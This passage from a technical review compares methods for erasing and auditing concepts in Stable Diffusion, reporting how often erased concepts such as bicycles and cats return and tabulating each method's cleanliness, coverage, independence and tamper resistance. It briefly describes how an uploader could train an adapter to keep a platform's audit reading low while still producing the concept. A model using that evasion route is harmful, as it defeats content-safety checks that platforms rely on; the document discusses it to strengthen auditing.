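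The researchers applied the audit to six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and counted only cases in which the edited model had passed an ordinary test. Bicycles returned in 81 to 100% of the test pictures for all five methods they could audit on that concept. Cats returned in 10% after one method and 81% after another, while Monet's style never returned. These rates somewhat overstate the audit's success because each is the better result from two versions of it. Some of the recovered pictures showed only the texture or parts of the object.

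If the signal makes the edited model produce a bicycle again, that doesn't prove the model had kept all its information about bicycles, since the signal supplies some of it. If no bicycle appears, a different signal might still have worked. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their audit also needs the original model, which a developer has but a platform may not. Still, the audit found differences between erasure methods that had all passed the ordinary test, which a probe that reads zero by construction can't do.

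### What each use requires

An editing direction has to change the concept without altering the rest of the image, but it can miss some forms of the concept. An artist who wants a slightly stronger smile loses little if the control fails on a few faces. An auditing signal doesn't have to produce a good picture, but it has to catch nearly every instance of the concept, be independent of the edit it checks, and stay reliable when someone tries to fool it.

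The table compares methods on these requirements. "Independent" means that the signal can check an edit without that edit determining the reading.

| Method | Changes pictures cleanly | Misses little | Independent | Resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASL | Yes for smiling, with one feature | For some attributes, with 16 features | No, if an edit uses the same features | Not tested |
| Attention subspaces | Mostly, if the edit is small | Not measured | No | Not tested |
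| Retrofitted concept layer | Often fails to add the concept | 72 to 90% of readings correct | No | Not tested |
| AHV-D&S | Little harm to ordinary pictures | No, much harmful content remains | No, it reads and edits the same attention | Not tested against targeted evasion |
| Audit by Shi and colleagues | Not designed for editing | Depends on the concept and the erasure method | Mostly | Not tested |
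| Gaussian probing | Can't edit | Yes, in small samples | Yes | Withstood one manipulation |

No method meets all four requirements. Shi and colleagues choose the features for their audit by comparing the original model with the edited one, so the audit is only mostly independent.

Resistance to tampering is the least tested property, and it is where editing and auditing conflict directly. An editing direction is most useful when many people have it, but an uploader who knows which direction a platform checks could train an adapter to keep that reading low while producing the concept some other way. A platform would therefore want to keep its auditing signal private, or at least use several signals that are hard to evade at once.

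One subspace can still serve for both editing and auditing if the concept's activation is measured before the edit. An operator who steers during generation can record w·h for each picture before subtracting it. This record shows which requests activated the concept but not whether the edit worked, so a separate filter still has to check the finished picture. After a weight edit, the edited layer never computes the original value, so it can't be recorded. A developer can instead keep the original weights and run the same prompts through both models. The original model's activations show which prompts used to activate the concept, and a classifier not used in the edit can then check what the edited model draws for them.
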